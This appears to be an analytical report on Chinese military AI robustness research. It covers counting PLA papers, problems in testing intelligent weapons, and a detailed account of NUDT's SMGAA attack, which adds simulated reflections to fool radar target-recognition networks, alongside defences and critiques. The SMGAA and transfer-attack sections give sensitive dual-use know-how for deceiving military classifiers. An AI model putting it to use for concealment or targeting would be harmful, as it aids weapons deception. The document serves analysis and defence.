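Such a count would begin with a list of institutions. CSET has published its search terms for the 37 PLA universities in Chinese and English, including many former names. Without "Second Artillery Engineering University", for example, a search would miss what the Rocket Force University of Engineering published under that name. The list also needs entries for the parts of the Academy of Military Sciences. CIRCL's *China Defence Universities*, a list drawn from ASPI's university tracker, names several, including an Artificial Intelligence Research Center.

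Civilian universities are harder to classify. The Seven Sons are among the top winners of the PLA's AI contracts, according to CSET, but their students tend to be civilians. ASPI counts at least 68 universities that are officially part of the defence system or under the state agency for the defence industry, and its tracker now covers more than 180, according to *The 2025 expansion*. Because each broader group adds many papers with no military purpose, a researcher should give separate totals for the PLA's own institutions, the Seven Sons and the rest.

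The next step is to find the papers. For those in English, a free dataset labels whether papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, are about AI safety. Anyone could filter it for NUDT to get a first estimate. ETO's *Documentation* for the dataset warns that the labels are missing for papers without an English title or abstract. Finding Chinese papers would require searching CNKI for keywords such as 对抗样本 (adversarial example), 鲁棒性 (robustness), 后门 (backdoor) and 数据投毒 (data poisoning). CSET's *Identifying AI Research* recommends this combination of a classifier for English and keywords for Chinese, though CSET did not directly test how accurate the keywords are.

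People then have to read the results and sort them into attacks, defences, papers that contain both, and tests under ordinary noise. NUDT's radar researchers, for example, have published both attacks and defences. Readers should sort papers by what the method does, because any attack can be described as a way to find weaknesses in one's own system. Even then, an attack paper may be useful for attacking an opponent's system or for testing one's own. Two readers should label the same sample independently and report how often they agree.

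Finally, the researcher removes duplicates and decides how to credit joint work. If a paper has one author from NUDT and four from Tsinghua, CSET would count it as one paper for NUDT, while ASPI's *Methodology* would give NUDT a fifth. The researcher should also divide the institution's total by its output of AI papers, or ordinary growth in AI research will look like growing concern about robustness.

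The choice of database, classifier and rule for crediting papers can change which country ranks first. ASPI put China ahead of the United States in highly cited machine-learning papers from 2018 to 2022. When CSET repeated the comparison with its own versions of all three, the United States came out ahead.

### How keywords change the answer

The eight titles below are invented, but they resemble what a Chinese defence university might publish. Five concern robustness, either to attack or to ordinary noise. Search A finds titles containing 对抗样本 or "adversarial example". Search B uses the shorter terms 对抗 or "adversarial". Search C finds everything in search B, plus titles containing 鲁棒 or "robust".

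| Invented title | On robustness? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR图像对抗样本生成方法 (Generating adversarial examples for SAR images) | Yes, attack | Found | Found | Found |
| Adversarial Training for Robust Radar Target Recognition | Yes, defence | | Found | Found |
| 基于生成对抗网络的雷达图像扩充 (Enlarging radar image sets with generative adversarial networks) | No | | Found | Found |
| 电子对抗智能决策方法 (Intelligent decision-making for electronic countermeasures) | No | | Found | Found |
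| 基于神经网络的无人机鲁棒控制 (Robust drone control with neural networks) | No | | | Found |
| 噪声条件下的舰船图像鲁棒识别 (Robust recognition of ship images under noise) | Yes, noise | | | Found |
| 欺骗红外检测模型的伪装贴片 (Camouflage patches that deceive infrared detection models) | Yes, attack | | | |
| 深度学习模型后门检测 (Detecting backdoors in deep-learning models) | Yes, defence | | | |

Five papers belong in the count. Search A returns one of them, with no wrong papers, and misses the other four. Search B returns four papers, of which two are wrong, and misses three that belong. Search C returns six, of which three are wrong, and misses two. The totals for B and C are each within one of the correct count only because the wrong papers happen to nearly offset the missed ones.

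The word 对抗 causes the most trouble in a military database. It means "adversarial" in 对抗样本, but it is also part of the usual Chinese term for electronic countermeasures, on which the PLA publishes a great deal. It is also in the name of generative adversarial networks, which engineers often use to produce extra training images. 鲁棒 ("robust") has long been used in control engineering, usually in work unrelated to image recognition. ASPI had the same kind of problem with "microsatellite", which can mean a small spacecraft or a repeating stretch of DNA.

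The choice of keywords also affects the apparent balance between attack and defence research. Search A returns one paper on attacks and none on defences, which would make the university appear to study only attacks, but the full set has two of each. Searching abstracts would recover some of the missing papers, but it would also return more irrelevant ones to remove by hand.

### Secrecy, missing data and the pressure to publish

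The omission of classified work is the only error that a better search cannot fix. Murphy (2024) reports in *The Seven Sons of National Defense* that more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for secret weapons research. Secrecy probably distorts the mix of published papers as well as the total. A researcher can publish an attack on a public American image set with little risk, but the PLA would hide a known weakness in a Chinese missile's seeker.

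Missing databases have become a bigger problem since the 2021 brief. ETO's *Documentation* for its research almanac explains that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, so the almanac covers only papers with an English title or abstract. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) also warns that many Chinese journals are missing. ASPI left out China's own citation database, partly to guard against authors who inflate one another's citations. The newest counts therefore include less of the PLA's Chinese-language work than CSET's did, and researchers cannot simply use them to extend CSET's trend line to 2026.

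Paper counts can be unreliable because they depend on the affiliations researchers list. COKI's *Chinese People's Liberation Army*, an open-access statistics page, credits the PLA with 9,700 papers from 2000 to 2024. Murdick and colleagues found 118,131 outside Chinese venues in ten years. Their figure includes the police forces, but most of the gap must come from researchers who list a university or hospital instead of the PLA. NUDT's total is also uncertain. Rankless' *National University of Defense Technology*, a citation data page, lists 8,500 AI papers in one version and 5,700 in another.

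Academic incentives inflate the number of papers. ASPI notes that universities often expect researchers to publish several papers a year, and Murphy heard from colleagues in China that authors trade citations, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. Adversarial examples suit researchers under this pressure because the standard test images are public and they can answer each new attack with a new defence. CSET also noticed that China's security-related institutions published more AI papers after the State Council's 2017 AI plan, when the government favoured the subject. A comparison with civilian universities would help separate military demand from academic fashion. If robustness papers took up a growing share of AI research at NUDT but not at Tsinghua, the PLA's needs would be a likely cause, whereas equal growth at both would point to a trend in the whole field.

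## Testing and evaluating intelligent weapons

An army uses test and evaluation (T&E), a set of trials and measurements, to decide whether a weapon works well enough to field. Engineers developed the usual T&E methods for machines that behave as their designers specified, and software that learns its behaviour from data is much harder to test.

### Why learning systems are harder to test

No army can test even a conventional missile in every situation it may meet. But the missile's motor obeys well-understood physics, so if it burns properly at −40°C and +50°C, engineers can be fairly confident that it will at 20°C. They can't make the same inference about a neural network, which may recognize a truck from 30 and 40 degrees but miss it at 35, because training doesn't guarantee that accuracy changes smoothly with the viewing angle.

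Testers therefore have to sample from the possible situations, and these multiply quickly. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a learned society, sets out a measure of coverage in *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), which divides the space of operating conditions into cells and defines coverage as the share of cells that contain data. If six conditions, such as range, viewing angle, weather, background, target type and jamming, were each divided into ten steps, there would be a million cells, and 5,000 trials could cover at most 0.5% of them.

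An AI system's capability also depends on the data used to create it, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), an American study. Testers should therefore regard a system retrained on new data as partly new. For example, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems*, report that Russian programmers used battlefield data from the war in Ukraine to raise the Lancet-3 attack drone's accuracy in recognizing armoured vehicles from 65% to 89%. But a system can make new errors even when its average accuracy improves. If an update made such a drone more likely to mistake buses for armoured vehicles, testers would discover this only by repeating the earlier tests.

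Components that pass their tests separately may still fail when combined. Suppose a drone's detector raises a false alarm in 2% of images, which its designers accept, and its tracker follows every target correctly when testers supply perfect detections. In flight, the detector processes ten images a second, so it gives the tracker a false target about every five seconds. Testers who had only tested the two components separately would not know how the tracker responds to these false targets.

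### What 300 clean trials prove

Let p be the probability that a weapon fails in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim only that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, rounded up. To claim a rate below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 475 trials in total, instead of 300, to claim a rate below 1%.

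CICC's reliability standard includes a formula for the probability that software fails on demand, which divides failures by requests. The formula gives 0% after three trials without a failure and also after 3,000, so a buyer would need to see the number of trials as well as the result.

The 3/n rule holds only for conditions like those tested. Three hundred successes in a clear desert give no limit on the failure rate in snow or under jamming. The trials must also be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each and the software reacts identically each time a scenario is repeated, they have effectively run 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%. The limit is even less reliable against an enemy, who could find the cause of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 random encounters and trigger it every time.

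### What the 59 articles say is missing

Some of the Chinese authors in Bresnick's sample of 59 articles make the same argument about coverage. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang wrote that future wars are too complex and uncertain for anyone to test autonomous weapons in every possible scenario, so nobody can fully evaluate them. They also warned that the tests themselves may cause safety problems. They were writing about arms control, whereas most of the other articles Bresnick cites on testing are about building or using such weapons, and their authors mainly want tests that make the weapons more dependable.

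Many authors complain about missing standards for data, software, interfaces and tests. Xu Chenhua wrote in 2020 that intelligent weapons were still in the early stages of standardization. Guo Yongjin and Ju Hongbin, writing about unmanned naval equipment, described development in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Others found no robust standards for collecting military data or for intelligent maintenance equipment. Without shared standards, manufacturers may record different data in different formats, and results from different test ranges may not be comparable.

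Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou, the missile engineers who wrote about seekers under jamming, call for standard data sets for testing AI-enabled missiles. Without a shared set, each laboratory chooses its own test images, so a system that scores 95% accuracy in one laboratory may perform worse than a system that scores 90% in another. Public radar research uses MSTAR as a shared data set, but a modern missile has to recognize much more than the vehicles in MSTAR.

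Some authors complain about the cost of trials. Under the 3/n rule, a manufacturer must fire 300 missiles without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. If each missile cost $1 million (an invented price), the missiles alone would cost $300 million.

Xue Ying and Fang Chao raise a more basic problem, that nobody knows how to measure a system's intelligence. A tester can measure a gun's range in metres, but no comparable unit exists for how well a drone judges an unfamiliar situation. Two drones may both complete nine missions out of ten, one because it judged the situations well and the other because the missions resembled its training. Xue and Fang argue that people will not trust a system whose level of intelligence they can't verify.

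Bresnick ranks weak standards and testing among the most serious obstacles to the systems the PLA wants for future wars. He notes that the articles contain more detail on how to set up good testing than on the flaws in existing tests, because Chinese researchers had only recently turned to the subject. The articles are therefore better evidence that the PLA lacked an established testing method around 2022 than that any weapon had failed its trials.

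### Simulation, ranges and step-by-step testing

Several authors propose simulation frameworks, especially for testing algorithms and weapons. A simulator can run thousands of engagements overnight, and testers can include situations too dangerous or rare for a live trial. Others want China to build test ranges specifically for unmanned equipment. Authors also call for standards for testing drone swarms, human-machine teams, and brain-computer interfaces.

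In the most detailed proposal, Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang propose that everyone involved in an intelligent weapon, from device makers to network suppliers and final users, rigorously test their own products before anyone links them into a "system of systems", in which separate systems, each useful alone, fight together. Bresnick gives the example of a drone that has to pass one test alone and then another as part of a swarm.

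Testing in steps helps engineers find the cause of a fault, since they already know which parts worked alone, but the number of combinations remains unmanageable. A swarm of ten drones, each of which may be working, damaged or out of contact, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations, not counting differences in weather or enemy action. The problem was still open when Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of system-of-systems*, called it a "new challenge" and proposed a research framework based on aerospace practice.

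### Scoring a decision system

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) say in *Autonomous Ability Evaluation Method for Intelligent Decision System Based on Machine Learning* that no fully satisfactory way exists to evaluate the reliability of decision-making software, such as software on board aircraft. Their software platform has three modules: one generates test cases, one calculates an index of generalization (how well the system copes with situations it did not meet in training), and one calculates an index of robustness. The platform displays the results for a user to inspect, and reliability is evaluated from the two indices.

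Suppose a program that controls a fighter wins 90 of 100 simulated engagements of the kind it trained on, 72 of 100 when the enemy uses new tactics, and 45 of 100 when noise corrupts its radar data. Dividing the last two results by the original 90 gives scores of 0.8 for generalization and 0.5 for robustness. The method needs both scores because their average, 0.65, would hide that noise is the program's main weakness. The scores also depend on the test cases, so a generator that produced only mild noise would make the program look robust.

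Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, lists the paper in its research catalogue. The entry does not show which authors work there or whether any belong to the PLA, so the paper is at most evidence of interest at a university with defence ties.

### How far to trust a simulation

Simulation solves the cost problem but adds a source of error. Three thousand simulated trials without a failure support a failure rate under 0.1% only in the simulated world. If the simulator models jamming wrongly, the weapon may fail in its first real engagement with a jammer. Engineers therefore ask how credible a simulation is, meaning how far its results can stand in for real-world results for a given purpose.

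*An intelligent credibility allocation method based on ML-PMRF for complex simulation systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this question to a simulation of an air-defence system and its opponents. To allocate credibility, designers decide how credible the whole simulation must be, divide it into subsystems, and work out how credible each subsystem must be for the whole to reach that target. They can then spend the most effort on the subsystems with the highest requirements. The "MRF" in the title stands for Markov random field, a network in which the value at each point depends on its neighbours, which suits a simulation whose parts affect one another.

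Zhang and colleagues' example has 13 subsystems, and the method gives them required scores from 0.74 to 0.90. They compare these results with those from two standard ways of calculating such a network, and the three results differ by no more than 0.04 for any subsystem. The agreement suggests that the calculation is stable, but the scores are targets, not measurements of how well any simulator matches a real battle. They are also not probabilities of being right, since multiplying all 13 would give only about 0.05.

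Engineers still need data from the real equipment to show that a subsystem meets its target, and the PLA has little such data from combat. The journal's web page lists no affiliations for Zhang and colleagues, so their paper shows that Chinese researchers study the credibility of military simulations, but it does not show that the PLA uses this method.

Two Chinese reviews suggest that the gap between simulated and real conditions remains wide. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Simulation Testing and Verification Technologies for Intelligent Systems*, found difficulties at every stage, including modelling the mission, building the simulation platform and evaluating the results. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in the civilian study *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, point out that most existing measures, such as accuracy or the success rate of attacks, work only in the laboratory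 and test one quality at a time. They call for realistic, reproducible test beds in which several faults occur at once. The defence writers had requested something similar several years earlier.

### Keeping weapon software working

Chen and colleagues published their article in the journal of the PLA's Information Engineering University. The journal's web page does not show where they work, but they write of "our army", as PLA authors usually do. The article discusses software support, the work that keeps software running as required after installation.

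They compare how hardware and software fail over time. Hardware fails often when new because of manufacturing defects, then rarely, then often again as it wears out. Software doesn't wear out. Its failure rate falls as programmers fix mistakes, then levels off, provided the fixes don't introduce new faults. This condition is harder to meet with a learning system, because retraining can change thousands of weights at once and nobody can tell from the weights which answers will change.

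Chen and colleagues are unusually direct about the PLA's shortcomings. They write that it started late, has a weak theoretical basis, and has issued no relevant standards or manuals for software support, so it still struggles to provide this support effectively. They also write that limits of space, cost and safety keep live tests from covering extreme or unusual conditions, so some software defects are discovered only in combat. They don't name a weapon or battle in which this happened, and they may mean armies in general.

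Chen and colleagues' main remedy is the digital twin, a computer model that receives data from a real piece of equipment and changes along with it. Engineers could test a software update on the twin in many situations before installing it on the weapon. But Chen and colleagues say most Chinese equipment has no complete twin. Their example is an unnamed ship's combat system, whose twin simulates the hardware but not the algorithms or faults of the fire-control software. Engineers could use such a twin to check that the launcher works, but not that the software would choose the right target.

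Elsewhere in the article they are more optimistic, reporting that several thousand defence companies have obtained certificates under GJB 5000B, a military standard for how organizations develop software, and that defects in military software have fallen by 20% as a result. They give no source for the 20% figure. A certificate shows that a company follows an orderly process, but such a process can still produce a network that fails on unfamiliar images.

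### Society standards and military rules

CICC's 2025 standards partly provide the common measures that defence writers wanted. Beihang helped to draft them, as did institutes of several state-owned defence companies, including ones for shipbuilding, ordnance and electronics. The lists of drafting organizations include no PLA unit, although the list for the reliability standard includes the University of Warwick in Britain. The standards are voluntary, and neither the reliability standard nor the testability standard lists a military standard among its required documents.

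CICC's *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) covers how easily and thoroughly people can test a system, not how well it performs. It divides testing into five layers: the data, the model, the application, the supporting hardware and software, and the complete system. It lists many ways to attack a model, from the one-step gradient method to searches for backdoors. Testers score the system on nine qualities, such as whether they can repeat a result or trace a fault to its cause. Experts weight the qualities, and the weighted total gives a grade from A (0.90 and above) to E (below 0.60).

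The grade can be misleading, because a system can get an A without being attacked. The number of attacks carried out divided by the number planned is only one of four measures of a quality called coverage. If the experts weight everything equally and a system scores 0 on this measure and 1 on all the others, its coverage score is 0.75 and its total is (8 + 0.75) ÷ 9, or 0.97. A team can also score 100% on the attack measure by planning only two attacks and carrying out both. Another formula is reversed. The "probability of test-data contamination" counts the runs without contamination, so a system with no contamination scores 100%.

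Some of the measures require access to the model's internals, for example to count how many of its artificial neurons the tests activate. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that many research methods are poorly suited to American military purchasing because the developer and the government are separate. A PLA tester who received only a finished product from a company would face the same problem.

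China's national military standards, known as GJB, carry more authority than those of a learned society, and the Central Military Commission also issues regulations. A limited search found no public GJB or commission rule from 2024 to 2026 specifically on testing AI equipment, though an unpublished one may exist. The civilian side has been more open, and the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025) sets out measures and methods for evaluating large AI models.

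The public military rules are general. The Central Military Commission's basic regulation on testing equipment has 56 articles and took effect on 10 February 2022, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022). *Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance* (2023), from the commission's Equipment Development Department, replaced two standards from 2006. Revised regulations on equipment research, in force since March 2025, cover quality control, acceptance procedures and safety, but Xinhua's summary, *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025), does not mention AI. These rules presumably apply to intelligent weapons as they do to other equipment, but a general duty to test a weapon does not specify how many situations the tests must cover or whether an update requires a new trial.

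The commission's regulations on military research awards, in force since July 2025, make combat effectiveness the "sole benchmark", according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on awarding military scientific research* (2025). An engineer can still win an award for making a missile harder to fool, but may find it harder to qualify with tests showing that a weapon is too dangerous to use.

Some engineers borrow from civilian practice. In *Research on the Application of GB/T 25000.51—2016*, Yang and Zhao (2024), who work for a technology company in Wuhan, adapt a civil standard for software quality to military software. Their method combines a review of the written requirements with tests of the running program. This suits software whose requirements people can write down in full. For a target recognition network, much of the requirement is contained in the example images, so reviewers would have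 to examine those as well.

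## An experiment in fooling radar image recognition

One attack listed in CICC's testability standard, the one-step gradient method, comes from research on ordinary photographs. In 2022 Peng and colleagues at NUDT published an attack designed for radar, the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA). It adds one to three simulated reflections to a radar image of a vehicle, chosen so that a neural network misidentifies the vehicle.

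Before Peng and colleagues' paper, researchers had been trying attacks designed for photographs on radar images since about 2020, and in 2021 another group used a model of radar reflections to fool a simple two-class classifier 42% of the time. The paper can fairly be called an early landmark because it tested eight modern networks, and because later researchers, some of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, compared their own attacks with SMGAA or criticized it.

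### Why changing single pixels makes little sense

A sticker on a road sign changes little of a photograph beyond the part that shows the sticker. In SAR, the computer combines many echoes into each pixel, and even a small metal object appears as a bright spot with fainter traces, called side lobes, on either side. An attacker could not use an object on the ground to brighten one pixel by a chosen amount without changing the pixels around it. To change pixels individually, he would have to break into the enemy's radar system and alter the image file, and with that much access he would have little need for an adversarial example.

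Pixel attacks are also fragile. The most successful one that Peng and colleagues tried, which searches for the smallest change that works, fooled the eight networks 99.8% of the time. The rate fell to 19.3% when they added slight random noise to the altered images, and to 0.2% when they smoothed the images instead. Adding three reflections fooled the networks 87.2% of the time, and the rate was still 86.8% after noise and 70.4% after smoothing.

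An earlier attack from the same NUDT group, which alters the speckle in the image, held up even better. At a comparable strength, it fooled the networks 85.6% of the time, and 83.4% after smoothing. Adding reflections is therefore not the only attack that withstands smoothing. Its advantage is that each added reflection corresponds, at least in theory, to a simple object.

### The scattering center model

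That correspondence comes from the attributed scattering center model, which Gerry and colleagues published in 1999. In this model, a vehicle's echo is again a sum over reflecting parts, each described by seven numbers. Two give the part's position, and the others give its strength, length, orientation, and how its echo changes with radar frequency and with viewing angle.

The formula for one part multiplies its strength by four factors:

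- The frequency factor depends on shape. A sphere's echo stays the same as the frequency rises, while the echo from a corner with three faces grows.
- The position factor accounts for distance, since an echo from further away arrives later and its wave is shifted.
- The length factor describes long straight parts, which reflect strongly when they face the radar squarely and weakly when they are turned.
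- The angle factor lets the echo of a small part fade slightly as the view changes.

The same formula, with different settings, covers eight basic shapes, including spheres, cylinders and corners. The program adds up the echoes over a range of frequencies and angles, then uses a Fourier transform to turn them into an image, much as a radar processor would.

SMGAA uses the model in reverse. Engineers normally use it to work out which parts produced a measured echo, but Peng and colleagues invent parts and calculate what they would look like. They add the image of these parts to the original image, and the program looks for the numbers describing the parts that maximize the network's loss on the correct label. It may add only a few reflections, each number must stay within a set range, and no added reflection may be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle.

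These limits make the attacker's task much harder. With three reflections, SMGAA can adjust at most 21 numbers, compared with 7,744 for a pixel attack on an image of 88 by 88 pixels.

### How the program searches

Like an ordinary gradient attack, the program increases the loss step by step. But the loss has many local peaks, where every small step makes the attack worse even though a much better solution lies further away. Simple gradient ascent often gets stuck at one of these peaks.

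Peng and colleagues use three remedies. The program starts with 100 random sets of reflections for each image and improves them in parallel. It varies its step size at random and adjusts the typical size based on which steps have worked. It also keeps about half of the steps that worsen the result, since they may help the search escape a poor local optimum. The search ends after 90 rounds, or earlier if the network's score for the correct label drops below 10%.

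Each search produces a solution for one image of one vehicle from one direction. If the radar flew past on a different heading, the program would have to search again.

### Results with one, two and three reflections

The eight networks learned to recognise ten vehicle types from 2,747 MSTAR images. Some were large general-purpose designs, and others were small enough to run on board an aircraft. The training images were taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal, and the 2,425 test images from 15 degrees. The networks' accuracy on unaltered test images ranged from 96.3% to 98.1%. For the attack, Peng and colleagues used 1,000 test images, 100 of each vehicle type, that all eight networks had labelled correctly, so the attack caused every error.

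A single added reflection fooled the networks 53.7% of the time on average. The average rose to 77.1% with two reflections and 87.2% with three. With one reflection, the rate ranged from 39.5% for MobileNetV2, a compact design, to 67.3% for AlexNet, an older one. With three, MobileNetV2 still had the lowest rate, but it mislabelled 74.8% of the images.

In the paper's most striking example, a network called AConvNet labels a Soviet 2S1, described as a rocket launcher but actually a self-propelled howitzer, as a tank with 97.43% confidence. The confidence is so high partly because the search stops when the correct label's score falls below 10%. The other nine labels then share more than 90%, and one of them often gets nearly all of it.

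Even so, the scores reveal a weakness in one popular safeguard. Sheng, Liang and Song want intelligent systems to hand over to people when the machine's confidence is low. But when three reflections fooled AConvNet, its average score for the wrong label was 91.0%, and confidence that high would not trigger a handover.

The fooling rate counts every wrong label equally. If a network labels a T-72 tank as a T-62, the attack counts as a success, though a pilot would probably still bomb the tank. Such mistakes may be common, because Peng and colleagues found that images of each vehicle were mostly mislabeled as one of two to five particular others, whichever network they attacked. They also tested only the last stage of target recognition, using small images with a vehicle already centered. In a wider scene, the bright points added to disguise a vehicle's type might make the vehicle easier to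 find.

### Training on the attack

A common defence is to attack a network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Peng and colleagues trained two copies of AConvNet this way, one on images with added reflections and the other on images altered by a standard pixel attack, and compared both with a normally trained copy. The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Test images | Normal training | Trained on added reflections | Trained on pixel attacks |
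|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One added reflection | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two added reflections | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three added reflections | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Pixel attack | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

The paper reports an average gain of more than 40 percentage points, which is consistent with the gains of 41.2, 44.9 and 38.2 points in its table, an average of 41.4. Performance on unaltered images fell by 0.7 points. To save computing time, the training used a weak version of the attack, with one starting set per image and 20 rounds, so the network learned to resist a stronger attack than the one it was trained on. Training on pixel attacks changed the results against reflections by less than three points.

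The bottom row shows that the network trained on reflections became far worse at resisting pixel attacks, falling from 41.9% to 13.4%. That may be acceptable if no enemy can alter pixels. But a buyer who is told that a network is "robust" learns very little unless the seller also names the attack. A tester who used only the pixel attack would rank these three networks in nearly the reverse of the order that matters on a battlefield.

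The defended network still mislabelled more than half of the images with three added reflections, and its average score for those wrong labels was 80.7%. Peng and colleagues ran this experiment on only one of their eight networks.

### A defence that is also an attack

Peng and colleagues write that radar recognition must be "highly reliable and safe, in addition to being accurate", because military and homeland security uses leave little room for error. They state that they intend to defend against both reflections that an enemy adds on purpose and those that occur by chance. They call the problem one of "safety", though an enemy's deliberate deception is a matter of security. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

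There are reasons to believe them. The defence works better than the usual one, and the paper reports it in full. The acknowledgements list civilian funders, chiefly the National Key Research and Development Program and the National Natural Science Foundation, and no PLA client. The group also published SMGAA in an American journal, where the people most likely to face it could read about it. The PLA would have had good reason to keep the method secret if it regarded it as a weapon.

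Most of the experiments, however, measure how well the attack works, how much interference it survives and which settings improve it. For future work, the authors planned real-world trials, stronger training, and an attack that carries over better to unknown networks. They describe the last aim as a way to understand the threat from an uncooperative opponent, but an attacker would need the same capability.

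The owner of a tank could use the same calculation that produces training images for a radar operator to work out which reflections might hide it. American researchers are open about this. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), which was funded by the Army Research Laboratory and co-written by three of its staff, takes SMGAA as its baseline and names both uses, deceiving an opponent's classifier and training one's own. It describes the attacker as someone trying to protect a target on the ground from recognition. The NUDT paper puts more stress on defence than the American one does, but that emphasis can't establish what the PLA would do with the result.

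### Attacking a network nobody has seen

The main success rates are for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the target network. In 2022 Peng and colleagues also took images with three added reflections, made to fool one network, and tested them on another, as an attacker with access only to a substitute would. The success rate averaged 25.7%, compared with 87.2% for a direct attack. The test still favored the attacker, because both networks had trained on the same radar images.

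Two years later, *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker without that advantage, who has only simulated images of his own vehicles. He uses them to train a substitute network and calculate the harmful changes, then applies those changes to real radar images, which eleven other networks classify. The best average success rate was 79.5% when the attacker could use real images and 42.5% when he could not. Each of the six attack methods compared lost at least 40% of its success rate without real images.

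To get a better substitute model, Peng and colleagues then made noisy copies of the simulated images to stand in for real ones. They adjusted the model until it gave nearly the same harmful direction for a clean image and its noisy copy. Changes calculated with this model depend less on details that exist only in the simulation. With a standard pixel attack and a common type of substitute, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 47.4%.

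The improved substitute was more useful to an attacker but worse at recognizing vehicles. Over repeated trials, its accuracy on real images fell from 66.5% to 46.8%. An intelligence service therefore could not judge an opponent's ability to attack by how well the opponent's own recognition software works.

The team also tried SMGAA under these conditions, on 100 images and four networks. Adding three reflections fooled the networks 26.3% of the time, or 35.3% with the improved substitute. The results are only roughly comparable with those of 2022 because the images and networks differ, but they suggest that an attacker without inside knowledge would fail about two times in three. That would be poor protection for a single vehicle, but if a commander were hiding 100 vehicles, the enemy's software could still mislabel about 30.

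The 2024 paper makes the question of motive harder to answer. It again argues for defence, with some logic, since a military that tests its own recognition system knows its own radar and software and can therefore act as a strong attacker and find the weak points first. Bo Peng, who co-wrote the paper and was also a corresponding author in 2022, now gave his address as NUDT's Test Center in Xi'an, which fits a testing purpose. But the paper's scenario, in which the attacker knows his own vehicles but has never seen the enemy's network or images, also matches the position of a PLA unit hiding from an American radar. The paper even discusses how such an attacker could learn the radar's frequency and resolution from intelligence and from the signals it sends out. The code and trained networks were published online, where either side can use them.

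### How real are the reflections?

Peng and colleagues ran SMGAA only on a computer. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study from Adelaide University in Australia, found that nobody had yet demonstrated such an attack against a working radar. It is therefore open to argument whether SMGAA's reflections could exist outside the computer.

SMGAA's weakest point is its use of the radar shadow, the dark area behind the vehicle. Its initial guesses for where to place reflections are on the vehicle or in the shadow, and many of the final reflections are in the shadow. That area is dark because the vehicle blocks the radar pulses, so an object there would have almost nothing to reflect. Both Ye and colleagues and Lemeire and colleagues make this objection. The American team wrote a version of the attack that keeps every reflection on the vehicle, and it clearly beat SMGAA on nine networks.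 The comparison favored their version, though, because they deleted SMGAA's off-vehicle reflections before scoring it. The result is better evidence of how heavily SMGAA relied on the shadow than of how good the replacement is.

A second difficulty is that SMGAA adds the brightness of the new reflections to the brightness of the original picture. Peng and colleagues argue that this is the same as adding the radar signals. The signals do add, but they are waves, and the picture records only the strength of their sum. If the vehicle's echo in some pixel has a strength of 0.6 and the added echo 0.3, the sum is 0.9 when the waves are in step and 0.3 when they are opposed. SMGAA always uses 0.9. The MSTAR radar had a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, so moving the reflector 8 millimetres towards or away from the radar would change the sum from one value to the other. The addition is nearly correct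 in the shadow, where the vehicle returns hardly any echo, but no radar pulse would reach a reflector there. A reflector could be placed on the vehicle, but the addition may be badly wrong in that part of the picture.

Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) at Central South University, also in Changsha, rejected this approach. *SAR-AE-SFP* calls attacks like SMGAA "pseudo physics" because they start from a single still image and ignore how the picture changes as the target moves. The team instead used three-dimensional vehicle models in a radar simulator and altered how strongly each small patch of a vehicle's surface reflects, so that the vehicle looked more like the ground around it. The simulator's output does not show which way to adjust a patch, so the program had to change the values slightly, run the simulation again and check whether the loss had gone up.

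Their results varied widely. One network labelled all the simulated vehicles correctly before the attack. Afterwards its accuracy fell to zero on the BRDM-2 armoured car and 17% on the T-72 tank, but was still 81% on the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun and 100% on the BTR-60 troop carrier. Cui and colleagues suspect that the BTR-60 looks too different from the other vehicles for a network to confuse them. The viewing angle also mattered. Averaged over ten networks, the attack on the T-72 succeeded 84% of the time from one range of directions and 48% from another. Each single-vehicle figure is based on only 36 images, and the network was trained using the same simulator that produced the attack. Lemeire and colleagues add that the simulator needs data on materials, which is hard to obtain. The "real physics" in the paper's title is still simulated, though the simulation covers more of the process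 than SMGAA does.

Lemeire and colleagues model how a reflector's echo changes with the radar's viewing angle, and search for one arrangement that works from many directions. With full knowledge of the network, their attack succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for random arrangements of the same reflectors. Stray metal near a vehicle would therefore seldom have this effect by accident. The 69.1% may be somewhat inflated because the network had trained on some of the test images, but the gap is too wide for that to explain.

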